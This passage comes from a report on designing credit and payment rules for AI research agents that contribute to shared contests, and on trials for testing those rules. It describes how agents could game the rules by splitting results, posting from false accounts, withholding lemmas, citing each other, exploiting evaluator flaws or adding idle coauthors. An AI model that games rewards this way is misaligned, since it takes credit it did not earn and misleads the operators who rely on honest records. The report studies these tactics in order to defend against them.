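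The upstream share causes the problem, not the payment by increment. Zanolini and Le consider rules that pay for a step based only on the scores before and after it. They prove that when scores are exact, the only such rules that resist both splitting and merging are those that pay for the rise in score according to a price curve fixed in advance. Payment by increment is the simplest example.

The operator could divide the upstream share in proportion to each earlier result's increment. A would then receive about 7.5 units in Case 1, close to the full amount. But the lemma's increment is zero, so A would get nothing in Case 2 from any part after the first.

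A better fix is to treat all of one owner's releases in a line as a single result. The operator then sees one refinement worth 21 points that used A's method, and A receives 8.4 points no matter how many parts C posts.

### False identities reopen the hole

The repair fails if C posts the four parts from four accounts that the operator can't connect. A is back to 4.375.

In Case 2, C can reduce A's share without splitting its own score, by moving a trivial part of its proof into a separate lemma and posting that from a second account. The minimum step doesn't prevent this, because lemmas earn an upstream share without raising the score, and C's proof really does use this one. One such lemma cuts A's share from 16 units to 8, and three cut it to 4.

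*Sybil-proof Answer Querying Mechanism* (2020) gives an exact condition for preventing an agent from gaining by using several accounts when a reward is shared along a chain. An agent must earn at least as much from one place in the chain as from two neighbouring places in a chain one place longer. The combined rule fails this condition because C keeps 60% of its increment with one account but 80% with two, earning 60% as the last author and 20% as one of the two earlier authors.

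Asking agents to name their sources doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose a rule has no way to distinguish an agent that honestly credits a stranger from one that credits its own second account. Zanolini and Le prove that such a rule can avoid both rewarding false credit and penalising honest credit only if being named raises an author's pay by no more than lying costs. That cost is the expected penalty for hiding a source plus any stake lost for naming a false one. In Case 2 the combined rule pays A 16 units for being named, so lying must cost at least 16. If confiscating C's 40 units is the only penalty, the operator has to catch at least 40% of hidden sources.

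Measuring dependence would avoid the need for declarations. The operator could remove A's contribution from the leading entry, see how far the score falls, and have C give A part of the difference. In an idealised model where any change can be removed and the result rescored, Zanolini and Le show that opening extra accounts gains nothing under such a royalty. But when they deleted an earlier solver's work from real later proofs on better.codes, 22 of 24 failed to build and the other two ran out of time, so none could be rescored. A renamed copy defeats the measurement, just as it defeats counterfactual credit. For now, the operator still has to find out who owns each account.

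### Eight tests and their signs of failure

The operator can insert each of the moves below into a test record. Since the operator knows who did what, it can compare the payments with and without the move.

| Test | What the tester does | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | Reposts the leading entry many times from a new account | The copier makes an average profit, or the author earns less |
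| Tweak | Changes one constant in the leading entry | The tweak earns more than it cost |
| Split release | Posts one finished result in several parts | The parts earn more than the whole |
| Interposed tweak | Posts a tweak just before a real refinement | The tweaker collects part of the refinement's reward |
| False identities | Posts the parts, or trivial lemmas, from several accounts | The accounts together earn more than one would |
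| Withheld lemma | Keeps a finished lemma private for a while | Waiting earns more than posting at once |
| False result | Posts an entry that exploits a known flaw in the evaluator | The operator releases the payment |
| Independent rediscovery | Has an agent without access to the record find a posted result | The rule treats the agent as a copier |

The combined rule should pass the tweak and interposed-tweak tests. It passes the split-release test once repaired, and fails the one for false identities.

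Exact copies can earn money if scores are noisy. Zanolini and Le trained a small language model and submitted a change that only renamed a variable. A check based on a single run accepted it 8 times out of 20. They prove that, with such noise, a rule that never takes money back can't pay for real improvements without also paying something, on average, for useless ones. They propose charging a fee for every submission and paying for the gain measured in fresh runs, not in the runs that led to acceptance. In their simulation, an agent that submitted 100 useless copies earned $16,707 when paid on the original runs and $6,172 when paid on fresh ones. With a fee of $61.78 per submission, its profit was about zero. But a submitter's code can affect how noisy its scores are, and useless entries with twice the expected noise still made $10,036. The combined rule already includes a replication, so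 it should pay for the gain measured in that replication.

The withheld-lemma test is harder to pass. With two equally able agents, posting the lemma beats withholding it only if A expects the operator to detect at least 96% of uses. Even with perfect detection, A may still gain by waiting. C could first post a proof that the solution follows if the lemma is true, and whoever then posts the lemma would complete the solution and keep 24 units instead of 16. In Zanolini and Le's model, the order of posting stops mattering only when the earlier author receives exactly half of the joint value. That share would leave C with 10.5 units in Case 1, less than its cost of 12, so no fixed share can both cover C's cost and remove the advantage of posting later.

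The false-result test depends on how the operator replicates results, because agents can sometimes choose the data they are tested on. In ECDSA.Fail, a contest to design quantum circuits, the test inputs depended on the submitted circuit and on a number that had no effect on how the circuit worked. According to Zanolini and Le, 19 of 400 accepted entries came only from searching for a number that gave luckier inputs. The replicator should therefore draw new inputs after the submission.

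In the rediscovery test, the second agent earns nothing for its result, but it shouldn't lose its other rewards for hiding a source.

These attacks are realistic. The tea.xyz scheme pays open-source developers in cryptocurrency, and in November 2025 AWS found more than 150,000 packages published to farm its rewards. OSV's *MAL-2025-83130* (2025), a database entry for one such package, describes scripts that automatically publish derivative packages under random names to inflate a developer's reputation.

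### Replaying an old contest

Before paying for a trial, an operator can use the record of an old contest to calculate what each agent would have earned under a new rule. Zanolini and Le did this with part of a 2026 contest to speed up a defence of Bitcoin against quantum computers. The record has 44 improvements by 27 solvers, and Zanolini and Le divided $20,000 among the 24 solvers eligible for prizes.

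Under the contest's published prizes, one solver could have gained $4,167 by posting the same work under several names. The winner of one period could have taken both first and second prize. Under payment by increment, a solver would have gained nothing by using extra names or splitting work. Someone who copied the final leader and added the smallest improvement on record would have won $20,000 under a winner-takes-all rule, but only $2.48 under payment by increment.

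A replay also shows how much the split of credit depends on the scale used to measure improvement. In a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, paying a fixed amount per second saved would give the first ten of 91 improvements 85% of the money, while paying for percentage reductions in time would give them 43%.

However, the solvers worked under the old rule, so a replay can't show whether they would have shared less, tried other approaches or copied more under a new one.

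### Running a trial

To see how agents behave under different credit rules, the operator should give several teams the same tasks, model and compute, and change only the rule. Each team should start with its own empty record so that results don't leak between teams. Useful rules to compare are a joint reward, all credit to the latest best result, credit for increments alone, increments with an upstream share, and the full combined rule. The last three add parts gradually, which helps show what each part contributes.

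*Cumulative Innovation & Open Disclosure of Intermediate Results* (Boudreau and Lakhani, 2013) used a similar design with people. It divided 733 participants into matched, independent groups to work on a bioinformatics problem. The groups differed in when participants disclosed their solutions. According to Innovation Growth Lab, the prizes totaled only $18,000.

Simulated laboratories for agents already exist. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes one in which ten agents compete to solve open problems and can pay one another for help. The researchers collected 380 runs and used them as training data. They also built a version in which the whole team shares one goal, so a similar setup could compare credit rules. The current rule is worth testing for gift authorship. For a paper worth *w*, a single author earns *w*, but two or more authors earn 2.2*w* in total. If two authors split that equally,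 an agent that adds an idle partner earns 1.1*w* instead of *w*.

The agents also need something at stake. The operator could let each agent spend its earnings on compute for the next task, or use the credit as the reward when training the agents. Describing the rewards in the instructions may not be enough, because some models help their team even when they know it costs them money.

The trial should measure at least four outcomes:

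- **True progress.** The operator scores each team's best result on tests that no agent has seen and that never affect its pay. Shin (2026) used a similar final test after AI agents had searched for better ways to combine economic forecasts, because it helps separate real improvements from those that only fit one sample.
- **Time to publication.** The sandbox logs show when an agent first had a working result, and the record shows when it posted it. Lemmas have no score, so someone has to find them in the logs.
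- **Variety of approaches.** The operator can count groups of similar entries at several similarity thresholds. In the MATLAB contests, variety fell as contestants refined the leading solutions, so the trial should track it over time.
- **Reward going to near-copies.** The operator can run the small-budget test on each rewarded change and add up the rewards for those that most fresh agents find. Planted copies show how many near-copies this check misses.

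Asaria and colleagues also plan to measure results per dollar when they compare Research City with other forms of organisation. They cite an earlier comparison of 16 agents in which a network with review panels and reputations produced better and more novel findings than independent agents on the same budget.

A trial needs many runs. Suppose final scores under the same rule vary between runs with a standard deviation of 8 points. The operator then needs about 40 runs of each rule to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two rules at the usual 5% significance level. With five runs of each, as in Park's experiment, the operator could reliably detect only differences of about 14 points or more. Testing every rule on the same set of tasks reduces the number of runs needed if much of the variation comes from the tasks.

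Finally, the operator should repeat the trial with a few agents instructed to earn as much credit as possible within the rules. A rule that works among cooperative agents may fail once one of them discovers that it can earn more by splitting one result into several releases.

### MACC and rewards that a computer designs

*MACC* (Oyama, Sakurai and Kashima, 2026) proposes a permanent setting for such experiments. It appeared at AAMAS 2026, a multi-agent systems conference, as a "Blue Sky" paper, a format for early ideas. Agents with different owners would work on the same dataset and post to a shared "blackboard", which would store their models, settings, scores and rewards, and record whether each entry is a new result or a reproduction.

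Intermediate results could earn rewards too. When one agent reproduces another's result under the same conditions, both would receive a reward. This would give agents a reason to document their own work and check each other's. But an owner could post a result from one account, reproduce it from another and collect both rewards. Oyama and colleagues recognise this risk, as well as the risk that agents will submit fabricated results in bulk.

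*From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026) describes a similar plan for Beach.Science, a public platform for research agents. The platform would reward agents with compute for work that is rigorous, new and useful to others. It would judge usefulness partly by citations, so agents could try to earn more compute by citing each other.

MACC stands out for its plan to have a computer design the reward rule, an approach called automated mechanism design that dates from 2002. *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks* (2026) explains that researchers have since trained neural networks to run auctions. The network takes the bids and outputs who gets what and at what price, and it is penalised during training when bidders could gain by lying. In MACC, a network would set the rewards, and the system would adjust the network using the blackboard's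 history of what agents tried and which results others reproduced.

Oyama and colleagues have not tested any of this. They pose four questions for future experiments: whether a mix of different agents searches better, whether the rewards improve reproducibility, whether automated design makes research more efficient, and how to keep a large open platform secure.

According to *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026), automated mechanism design mostly assumes that agents have known goals, a limited set of actions and a fairly stable environment. But research agents can invent new actions, such as cutting a proof into trivial lemmas. A network trained without examples of this trick may not guard against it, so its training should include the eight tests above. The operator would also have to train it on hidden tests, because a network that maximises the visible score may learn to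 reward agents for fooling the evaluator.

The amount of work required is another obstacle. Trying 100 versions of a rule five times each on a project like Case 1 would use 31,000 units of the agents' work. An operator could more easily tune the combined rule, which has only two main numbers, the minimum step and the upstream share. Agents can also calculate in advance what reward such a rule will give. If a neural network sets the reward and keeps changing, A can't tell whether the reward for a lemma will cover the 15 units of work needed to prove it, and may decide not to prove it.
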